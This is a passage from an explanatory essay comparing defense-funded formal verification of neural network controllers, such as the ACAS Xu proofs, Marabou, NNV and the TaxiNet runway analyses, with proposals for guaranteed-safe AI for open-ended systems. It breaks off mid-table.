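# Defense-funded neural network verification and guaranteed-safe AI: whether proofs about bounded controllers extend to open-ended systems

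## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as its designers have modeled it, satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows. Engineers apply it to hardware and ordinary software, and since 2017 researchers have applied it to neural networks large enough to advise an aircraft in flight. US defense agencies have funded several programs on vehicles that contain such networks. In 2024 a group of computer scientists proposed comparable guarantees, which they called guaranteed safe AI, for AI systems far more capable than any autopilot.

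*Reluplex* (2017) is an early example of such a proof. In it, Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined 45 neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The inputs describe the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder. The output is either a turn advisory or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can hold its course. The team proved, among other things, that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course. Test flights could not establish this, because there are too many possible combinations of readings to try them all.

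An AI agent that writes and runs software and sends messages on a user's behalf also produces outputs, some of which could do great damage. Whether the same kind of proof could make such an agent safe depends largely on what the proof is about. A case with two aircraft illustrates this.

### Two aircraft, 30 meters apart

The case comes from Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory. A wingman flies in formation with a leader at the same altitude, and the two must never come within 30 meters of each other. Eight numbers describe the situation at any moment: two coordinates and two velocities for each aircraft. With the leader at (x_L, y_L) and the wingman at (x_W, y_W), the requirement becomes

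√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0, at all times.

This is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Anyone with the eight numbers can check, without making a judgment call, whether the aircraft meet it now.

An aircraft can meet the separation requirement now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. Suppose the wingman is directly behind the leader and closing at 20 meters per second, and full braking reduces the closing speed by 4 meters per second every second. The wingman then needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 meters to stop closing. If it starts braking at a separation of 80 meters, it can just keep the required 30 meters, but at 79 meters braking can no longer prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that meets the requirement now, from a safe set, which contains only states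 from which the system will keep meeting it forever. The engineer wants to prove that the system starts in a safe set and never leaves it.

Even 80 meters is safe only if the controller brakes at once. If it reacts half a second late, the wingman travels another 10 meters and ends up 20 meters from the leader. Safety in this sense is a property of the closed loop, meaning the controller and its environment acting on each other over time, and is not defined for the airframe or the controller alone.

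The ACAS Xu proof is limited for the same reason. It relates the readings that go into a network to the advisory that comes out, but whether two real aircraft miss each other also depends on how sharply they can turn and what the intruder does next. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which defined the guaranteed-safe approach, distinguishes specifications over inputs and outputs from specifications over inputs and outcomes. To prove anything about outcomes, an engineer needs a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs change its surroundings. For the wingman, this means equations of motion, including the braking rate.

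That figure may be wrong. If the real aircraft slows by only 3 meters per second each second, ending the approach takes about 67 meters, and a wingman that begins to brake at 80 meters comes within about 13. The proof is correct, but it is about an aircraft that brakes harder. A cautious designer can instead put a range into the model, such as every braking rate from 3 to 5, and require the property to hold for all of them. A model that includes everything that can really happen, and possibly more, is a sound overapproximation, and a proof about it also applies to the real system. Allowing for the wider range reduces performance, because at the same closing speed the wingman must now begin to brake at about 97 meters.

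So far the controller could be a few lines of arithmetic. It could also be a learned controller, which gets its behavior from training and is usually a neural network. The specification and the equations of motion stay the same. The verifier is the procedure that produces or checks a guarantee that the specification holds in the world model. Its task is much harder with a neural network, because nobody can read the network's behavior off its thousands of numerical weights.

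### Building it right, and building the right thing

Engineers separate verification from validation. Hobbs and colleagues describe verification as asking "Did we build the system right?" and validation as asking "Did we build the right system?" A proof addresses only verification. If 30 meters turned out to be too close in the wake of a heavy leader, or if a third aircraft joined the formation, the wingman's controller would still satisfy its specification in every modeled case, but the formation would be dangerous. Checking how well a model represents reality is a further task, called model validation, and no proof inside the model can do it.

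The CompCert compiler shows both the strength of verification and its limit. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and CompCert comes with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the programming-language researcher John Regehr stress-tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. In 2011 he reported 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. Those few were in its front end, which was unverified at the time, and in its model of the hardware. In the middle of the compiler, which the proof covered, about six CPU-years of testing found none of the errors that Regehr had found in that part of every other compiler. This is an impressive record for a proof, and it shows that the assumptions are the place to look for errors in a verified system.

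The wingman has a bounded controller, meaning one with few inputs and outputs, a known task and a known operating environment. Dalrymple and colleagues note that writing specifications for such controllers is routine. An open-ended system is an AI system whose tasks, actions and surroundings nobody has fixed in advance, such as a general software agent. It has no obvious counterparts to the eight numbers, the 30 meters and the equations of motion. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favor guarantees, illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

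### Who has paid for what

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded proofs about military vehicles before it turned to learned controllers. Its solicitation *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)*, dated February 23, 2012, called for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, that would be functionally correct and meet appropriate safety and security properties. The program had three 18-month phases. The proofs covered conventional software for quadcopters, helicopters and automobiles. According to Fisher and colleagues, the aim was to remove the bugs that let hackers take over a vehicle.

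The Air Force, meanwhile, was putting into service run time assurance, which monitors a controller in operation and overrides it before it can leave the safe states. In the fall of 2014 F-16s began to carry one such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, and in May 2016 it pulled a jet out of a dive after the student pilot had lost consciousness. The controller in that incident was a human being, about whose behavior little can be proved. Under this approach engineers have to verify the monitor and its backup maneuver rather than the main controller, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that this task does not grow harder as the main controller grows more complex.

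Learned controllers became the subject of a DARPA program when DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy on August 16, six months after the ACAS Xu proof appeared. In *Assured Autonomy*, the briefing that introduced the program, its manager, Neema (2017), argued for it partly by citing a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation could reduce the number of physical trials, but in the agency's view it gave very little confidence about rare and disastrous events. Proofs now had to cover a whole vehicle with at least one learning-enabled component. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* gives the goal as "continual assurance": engineers grant assurance provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate it in operation as the vehicle and its environment change. The program had about $15.7 million in fiscal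 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, with a request for $25.6 million for 2020.

On June 3, 2022, DARPA (2022) sought proposals for a successor, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). Sandeep Neema conceived both programs, according to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema*. A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit rules or logical reasoning. DARPA hoped the symbolic part would make assurance possible while the learned part handled real-world uncertainty. In the planned demonstration, which went well beyond vehicle safety, an autonomous system would map a dense, changing city for soldiers and help them characterize friendly, hostile and neutral parties.

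Alvaro Velasquez had taken over as manager by the time DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the teams. In it, he informally described trust as confidence in a system's "ability to perform an underspecified task". Assured Autonomy had promised evidence about "explicitly stated functional and safety goals", so his description is a step from the bounded towards the open-ended, though an informal remark should not be given too much weight.

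ANSR's funding was modest, at about $47 million over four years. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, drawing on the Pentagon's budget documents, gives $9.62 million for fiscal 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026. It attributes the 2026 drop to a reshuffling of budget lines and, probably, to the program's approaching end. The research institute SRI, one of the contractors, lists its share as $5.4 million in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*.

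The guaranteed-safe AI paper appeared in May 2024 with 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both well known for warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity. In principle, the proof can cover any AI system, including one more intelligent than people, and the guarantee rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The lead author, David Dalrymple, then worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs a program along these lines with £59 million, more than ANSR's four budgets combined. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program now aims to let fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, so that the code, control systems and models the agents produce come with quantitative guarantees. Possible applications include securing software, balancing energy grids and designing clinical trials, though the program has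 concentrated on cybersecurity since May 2026.

The military programs and guaranteed-safe AI differ mainly in the kind of system about which they hope to prove something. Private donors have supported much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI, but ARIA, which funds work on guaranteed-safe AI, is a public funder with civilian aims. Some people have also been involved in both efforts. Clark Barrett is an author of both the ACAS Xu proof and the guaranteed-safe AI paper. Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA "Game Changer" Award* lists Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, among the former managers of HACMS.

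### The positions

Researchers who verify networks hold that a trained network is a mathematical object and that exact proofs about it are possible and worth having. Engineers who assure whole vehicles respond that the property that matters belongs to the whole closed loop, which includes the vehicle's sensors, its physics and its changing surroundings. Advocates of run time assurance would leave the complex controller unproved and verify the simpler mechanism that can overrule it. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI believe that world models, specifications and verifiers can grow with AI until they cover systems more capable than people. Sceptics doubt that proof is a route to safe advanced AI, because they think the worst dangers arise where nobody has an adequate model or specification. Others would use proof mainly to secure the software and infrastructure around AI, and would leave other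 methods to handle alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend.

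## The case for proving properties of the trained network

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so the same inputs always give the same outputs. It computes them using only multiplication, addition and simple operations such as the ReLU. The weights may be unreadable, but they are known, and mathematicians routinely prove things about functions too complicated to picture. Researchers who verify networks state a property for a whole region of inputs and try to prove that it holds at every point in the region.

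Testing a sample of inputs cannot prove that a trained network will behave correctly on the inputs that were not tested. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a neural network can fail on an input that differs only slightly from one it handled correctly.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units. Its output is

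y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

Suppose the specification is that y must never exceed 1.5. A million random trials would all satisfy it without proving that it holds for every input.

The proof method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same limits, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent even though the first is positive only when x1 is larger and the second only when x2 is larger.

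A better proof splits the problem into two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1, as the specification requires.

This works because a ReLU unit has only two modes: it either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, and linear programming, a standard optimization technique, quickly finds its largest output. But n units have 2^n combinations of modes, so the 300 units of a single ACAS Xu network produce about 2 × 10^90 linear problems. Many combinations are impossible (in the small network, both units can never be positive at once), but a practical method has to rule them out without listing them. Because the problem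 is NP-complete, nobody expects a method that is fast on every network, and researchers hope instead for one that is fast on the networks that matter.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to avoid most of the splits. It extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear programming, to search for a counterexample, an input inside the region whose output breaks the property. For the small network, it would search for inputs that make y larger than 1.5. During the search, Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, and repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit into its two modes only after repairing that unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of every quantity, and a unit whose input can no longer be negative needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often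 settled the modes of all the others. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, which proves the property.

Earlier tools made for neural networks had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple ACAS Xu problems, with four hours for each. The best solver finished three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

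The ACAS Xu networks were built to save storage. The original system looks up its advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that approximate the table need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

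Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties in terms of these numbers. Two of them are:

- **Property 3.** The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. Then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.
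- **Property 8.** The previous advisory was "weak left" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about another 100 seconds. The intruder is behind and to the right, at any distance up to 60,760 feet, and flies in nearly the same direction, with both speeds between 600 and 1,200 feet per second. Then the lowest score belongs to "clear of conflict" or to "weak left".

Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours, or about eleven minutes per network. It disproved property 8, which applied to one network, after about eleven hours by finding an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Engineers had already noticed this kind of discrepancy in simulations and planned to remove it by retraining.

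Running time varied widely. One property took 50 hours to check on a single network, and the check of another, which covered every distance, angle and speed in the system's range, never finished. Robustness tests showed that the size of the input region matters a great deal. At one sample point, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same when no input changes by more than 0.01, and about four hours when the inputs can change by up to 0.1.

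### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou started as a new implementation of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a different default search procedure. It adds up how much the current guess violates each ReLU constraint and tries to reduce the total to zero. Marabou now alternates this search with a second technique, which bounds the whole network at once by replacing each ReLU with straight lines.

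The small network shows why straight lines help. Write z for x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 1. On that range the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. In the same way, ReLU(−z) ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (1 − z)/2 = 1,

which proves the specification without a single split. Unlike intervals, the lines preserve the fact that one unit goes down as the other goes up. In larger networks the result is rarely so neat, and the tool then splits a unit and draws tighter lines in each half.

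Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 problems. The newer version was at least ten times faster on 263 of them, and median memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. Other groups have gone further by running such calculations on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still include 186 ACAS Xu problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They note that the original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and that some problems did not finish. The French tool PyRAT now takes one to two seconds on each of the first 28.

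A verifier is a complicated program, and a bug in it could produce a false proof. Marabou can therefore record its proof as a certificate, which a separate checker verifies line by line. It produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. The checker confirmed over 99.99 percent of the more than 1.46 million final cases in those certificates, and a trusted general-purpose solver confirmed the rest. So far, Marabou can produce certificates with only some of its features.

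### From the network to the closed loop

Property 3 applies when it is almost too late to avoid a collision. Two aircraft flying at each other at a combined 1,940 feet per second close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second, and even under a strong advisory an aircraft turns at only 3 degrees per second. Researchers have therefore extended their tools from the network to the closed loop, as *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) recommends.

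One way to check behavior over several steps is to chain copies of the network together. Wu and colleagues describe a study of whether a robot's navigation network could get it stuck in an endless loop. The researchers encoded the network several times, added equations that turn each action into the robot's next state, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that other search methods had missed, and loops of this kind also occurred on a real robot. But every further step adds a full copy of the network, with all its ReLUs, so long runs quickly come to require a lot of computation.

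Reachability analysis instead follows a set of states forward in time. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) traces the approach to a merger of older techniques for neural networks and for dynamical systems without learned parts. A simplified version of the two-aircraft example, without inertia, shows how it works. Once a second, the wingman's network, which has one unit, reads the gap d in meters and directly sets the closing speed to ReLU(0.2d − 8) meters per second. The gap starts between 80 and 100 meters and must never fall below 30.

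The analysis first bounds the network's output over the whole set of states. For gaps between 80 and 100 meters, the closing speed is between 8 and 12 meters per second. The analysis then moves the set forward by one second. With plain interval arithmetic, the new gap lies between 80 − 12 = 68 and 100 − 8 = 92 meters. Finally, the analysis checks whether the new set contains any unsafe state. If it doesn't, the analysis repeats these steps from the new set.

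A gap of 68 meters cannot occur after one second, because a wingman at 80 meters would have to close at the speed the network sets at 100 meters. The true new gap is d − (0.2d − 8) = 0.8d + 8, which lies between 72 and 88 meters. The interval method's overestimate of this range is small at first but compounds with each step. After six seconds the method gives a lower limit of about 23 meters and raises a false alarm, although the real gap is between 50 and 56 meters. A useful reachability tool therefore has to track how the network's output depends on the state.

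*Verisig* (Ivanov and colleagues, 2018) achieves this by modeling the network, like the vehicle, as a hybrid system, which is a system that mixes continuous motion with jumps. Its networks use sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped functions, instead of ReLUs. If a quantity g starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate z·g·(1 − g) for one unit of artificial time, it ends at exactly the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each layer of the network can therefore be represented as a short stretch of continuous motion, and the passage to the next layer as a jump. Verisig joins the network's hybrid system to the vehicle's and analyzes the combination with an existing reachability tool for hybrid systems. Ivanov and colleagues tried it on a controller from reinforcement learning and on a network that imitates a conventional controller which plans ahead.

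NNV, from Vanderbilt University, stays closer to the geometry. It describes a set of states as a star set, which consists of all points

x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, where the numbers α satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

Here c is a central point and the v's are directions in which the state can vary. For the wingman, the starting gaps are 90 + 10α, with α between −1 and 1. The network turns them into closing speeds of 10 + 2α, so the new gap is (90 + 10α) − (10 + 2α) = 80 + 8α, which gives the correct range of 72 to 88. Because the same α appears in both expressions, the star preserves the relationship between gap and speed. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, the exact method splits the star in two and follows both pieces. The approximate method keeps one star and bounds the ReLU with straight lines, as above, which makes the star slightly too large. Tran, Johnson and colleagues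 (2020) report in *NNV* that the closed-loop analysis can be exact for ReLU-type networks when the vehicle's equations of motion are linear. When the equations are nonlinear, NNV has to overapproximate. The two case studies were ACAS Xu and a cruise control system that keeps its distance from the car ahead.

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested the current version on 20 instances of ACAS Xu's property 3, with a limit of 15 minutes each. For comparison, they ran a commercial MathWorks library, which could handle this kind of property only with interval bounds.

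| Method | Proved | Violation found | Undecided | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (MathWorks) | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| NNV, exact stars | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| NNV, approximate stars | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Intervals failed here, as they did on the two-unit network. The approximate stars took 0.7 seconds on average and proved more than the exact ones, which repeatedly timed out. The three violations probably come from the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out of property 3, so they do not necessarily contradict the 2017 proof. Those networks are all for situations in which the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, and "clear of conflict" may well be the right advisory. The table covers the network alone, and a closed-loop analysis has to repeat such a calculation in every control period.

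Even a successful run covers only a limited time, perhaps a minute of flight. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) avoids this restriction by first proving a property of the physics. In the wingman example, if the closing speed in meters per second is never more than d − 40, a gap of at least 40 meters will still be at least 40 meters one second later, whatever the controller. The next step is to show that the network keeps to this speed limit, which it does because 0.2d − 8 is a fifth of d − 40. Together, these proofs show that the formation stays safe indefinitely, and the only proof about the network concerns its inputs and outputs. This result is attractive to people who want to verify networks because they only need to prove something about the network alone, provided that somebody has worked out which property to prove.

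*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had yet proved that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions from every starting position. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) then analyzed the closed loop by rounding the states to a grid and tracing the possible encounters backwards. Even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every advisory instantly and ideally, and an intruder that only flies straight, they found the system unsafe. They also remark that most earlier work had concentrated on properties of the networks and neglected collision avoidance, which is the system's purpose.

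Their result shows that a network can satisfy a list of sensible properties and still fail at its job. It can also be read as an achievement of formal analysis, which exposed a defect in networks that researchers had been studying for five years.

### Who paid for the tools

Defense agencies financed only part of this work. Katz and colleagues thank Intel for a grant. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the US National Science Foundation, Israeli, British, Chinese and European research funders, and a Ford project, among others, but no defense agency. The National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and DARPA funded Tumlin and colleagues. Ladner and colleagues cite several Air Force awards and the same DARPA contract number as Tumlin and colleagues, which they attribute to ANSR, the neurosymbolic program. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the competition's computing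 time.

The universities behind the closed-loop tools also worked for the Pentagon more directly. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists teams from Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania, where Verisig was developed, in the Assured Autonomy program. They worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor. The program's Assured Autonomy tools portal is meant to offer publicly available tools for commercial as well as defense use.

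### What a proof covers and what it assumes

A completed proof holds for every input in its region, so nobody has to estimate how likely a bad input is or guess which inputs an adversary would try. A failed attempt can also be useful because it may produce a specific input for engineers to examine, as it did for property 8.

The region a property covers may be small, however. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million, by volume, of the full range of distances, angles and speeds. Volume is a crude measure, because a fast head-on encounter matters more than most of the remaining space. Still, a reader who hears that the networks "have been verified" could easily imagine a much larger region.

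A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new proof. Even without retraining, engineers often round the weights to fit a small processor, and the processor's arithmetic can differ slightly from the arithmetic in the proof. NNV can account for some of these differences by treating weights as ranges. Tumlin and colleagues let the weights of one layer vary by 0.2 percent of the layer's range, roughly the rounding error of 8-bit storage. They could still prove that the network would classify 69 of 100 handwritten digits correctly, compared with 13 using an earlier method.

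The specification also has to be right. Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Of the 36 networks they tested, 35 violated this requirement. They then judged the behavior acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The search could not show whether the requirement was right, because that is a question of validation.

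Finally, somebody has to connect the network's numbers to the world. Wu and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between requirements, which people state in terms of aircraft and distances, and the lists of rescaled numbers that a verifier handles. With ACAS Xu the translation is fairly easy, because each of the five inputs is a physical quantity with a known unit, and the proof assumes that the sensors report it correctly. A controller that steers by camera instead receives thousands of pixel values, and nobody knows how to specify which combinations show a runway.

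## The case for assuring a whole vehicle that sees and learns

Nobody can specify a runway in pixels, but it is easy to measure whether an aircraft is on one. Engineers who assure whole vehicles therefore state the requirement in terms of the vehicle's position and motion. They treat the camera and the network as parts of the closed loop and ask whether the vehicle stays safe despite the network's mistakes.

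DARPA used car brakes to explain the problem when it launched Assured Autonomy in 2017. Engineers could already assure the safety of manual brake-by-wire, in which electronics pass on the driver's command. They could not do so for a car that brakes by itself to avoid collisions, because that system contains a vision sensor, a trained network and a controller that learns how the car behaves.

### Assurance after deployment

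To show that a vehicle is safe, engineers prepare an assurance case, which is an argument based on evidence. DARPA says the existing standards mostly suit systems with a human operator and assume that a system stops learning once it is in service. A vehicle that keeps learning violates that assumption, and even one with a frozen network will meet weather and surroundings that its designers never tested.

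Under continual assurance, the claim made at design time comes with conditions. Suppose engineers show that an aircraft stays near the centerline as long as its position estimate is off by at most half a meter, and that the estimate is that accurate for images like those in the test data. During operation, a monitor checks whether the images still resemble the test data. If they don't, the claim no longer applies and the aircraft has to do something safer, such as stopping. The engineers can later use the recorded images to repair the network or extend the evidence.

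*Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes Vanderbilt's part of the program as turning the assurance argument into "a dynamic, operational concept". HRL Laboratories, another contractor, applied the idea to an Army ground vehicle. DARPA reports that HRL combined computer-checked proofs about mathematical models of the learned components with a monitor that measures how far the vehicle's behavior departs from those models. The ACAS Xu proofs had no such monitor to check their assumptions.

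### TaxiNet and the search for failures

Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy. This experimental system steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. A forward-facing camera on the right wing supplies images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its direction and the centerline (the heading error). A conventional controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. One version of the network has 24 layers and takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 input numbers, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network.

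Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, also wanted to test runs that start up to 8 meters away from it. For these they required

◇[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5),

where CTE is the size of the cross-track error in meters, ◇[0,10] means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds" and □ means "at every moment from then on". The formula contains no pixels, and a computer can check it against any recorded run.

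A computer can also measure by how much a run meets or misses such a requirement, which is called robustness. For the simpler rule that the aircraft must always stay within 1.5 meters, robustness is the smallest margin during the run. An aircraft that strays at most 1.2 meters scores 0.3, and one that strays as far as 4 meters scores −2.5. A search program can use these scores to look for conditions that bring the aircraft closer to failure.

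VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, ran these tests in the X-Plane flight simulator. It varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. The Berkeley team did not know which images Boeing had used for training. In more than 4,000 random 30-second runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55 percent of the time, and in 9.1 percent of runs the aircraft left the runway.

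TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off about 1,350 to 1,500 meters along the runway, where another runway crosses and the painted lines disappear. Its erratic performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain, because the images were bright and sharp. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations stopped. They repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, and the aircraft met the requirement every time, which showed that the network had caused all of these failures.

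This is good evidence for stating requirements at the level of the vehicle. Anyone writing a specification for the network alone would have had to anticipate shadows, but the vehicle-level limit of 1.5 meters exposed the problem without that foresight. The search still depended on a simulator that renders shadows and on the team's decision to vary the time of day.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new sets of images, each the same size as the original set.

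| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still strayed several meters from the centerline there and did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues call a 14 percent failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, and add that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

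Each failure shows that the simulated aircraft can fail, but as with any testing, the successful runs don't guarantee success in untested conditions. The percentages apply only to one simulated runway and the mix of conditions the team chose, so a mix with more early mornings would have made the original TaxiNet look worse.

### A proof with a generated runway

A proof has to cover every image the camera might produce. Closed-loop methods that divide each input's range into bins cannot do this directly. Even an 8-by-16-pixel grayscale image, with two bins per pixel, would have 2^128 combinations (about 3 × 10^38), and nearly all of them would look like static.

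Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) found a way around this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, with funding from NASA and the National Science Foundation. (The lead author is Sydney Katz of Stanford; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) They trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes runway images while a discriminator learns to tell them from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's cross-track position p, its heading error θ and two numbers for other variation, such as where the aircraft is relative to the dashes of the centerline. Connecting the generator to the control network gives a single network with four inputs, which existing tools can handle.

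The aircraft moves according to three equations:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ  
p ← p + v·Δt·sin θ  
θ ← θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

Here φ is the steering angle, v is the speed (5 meters per second), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 meters), and Δt is the time step. The controller uses the network's estimates of p and θ in the first equation. If an aircraft is 2 meters off the centerline and parallel to it, a perfect estimate gives a steering angle of −1.48 degrees. But if the estimate of p can range from 1.5 to 2.5 meters, depending on the generated image, the angle can range from −1.11 to −1.85 degrees, and the analysis has to cover that whole range.

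Sydney Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells (128 by 128). For each cell, they used a verification tool to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause, then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might enter next. They proved that an aircraft anywhere on the runway, whose edges are 10 meters from the centerline, stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft near an edge and pointing outward, which probably has no room to turn. They also proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading within 10 degrees of straight reaches a small region near the center within 16 seconds and remains there.

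The guarantee covers only the images that the generator can produce. Sydney Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-meter stretch of one runway, so even the "true" images came from a simulator. Their first results showed that the generator often made flawed images when its two extra inputs were near the ends of their range of −1 to 1, so they restricted both inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed about a third of the possible combinations. The restriction may well have been reasonable, but it means they adjusted the model of the world after seeing how it affected the proof.

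To measure how much the generator leaves out, Sydney Katz and colleagues searched for the generated image closest to each training image. One generator did poorly because it had learned to produce only views between the centerline dashes, so they used another. The measure doesn't account for conditions missing from the training images. They left other weather and times of day to future work, and their stretch of runway starts about 300 meters along, far from the crossing at 1,450 meters. The proof therefore doesn't cover the kinds of conditions in which Fremont and colleagues found the worst failures.

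It also concerns a much smaller network. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made the proof manageable, including shrinking the color images to 8 by 16 gray pixels. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) later analyzed the same kind of generated-image system without dividing time into steps. The proof also leaves out random noise. *SAVER* (2024) added noise to every pixel of the reduced images and started the aircraft 5 meters from the centerline. The aircraft could not meet the requirement of a 90 percent chance of being within 1 meter of the centerline after 100 meters of taxiing. That requirement is much stricter than staying on the runway, so the result does not contradict the proof.

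### Error rates in place of the camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used the full-size network and did not try to model images at all. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions, and the team divided position into five bands and heading into three. They then counted how often the network put an image in each band. For heading, the percentages were:

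| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Straight | 30.4 | 67.5 | 2.1 |
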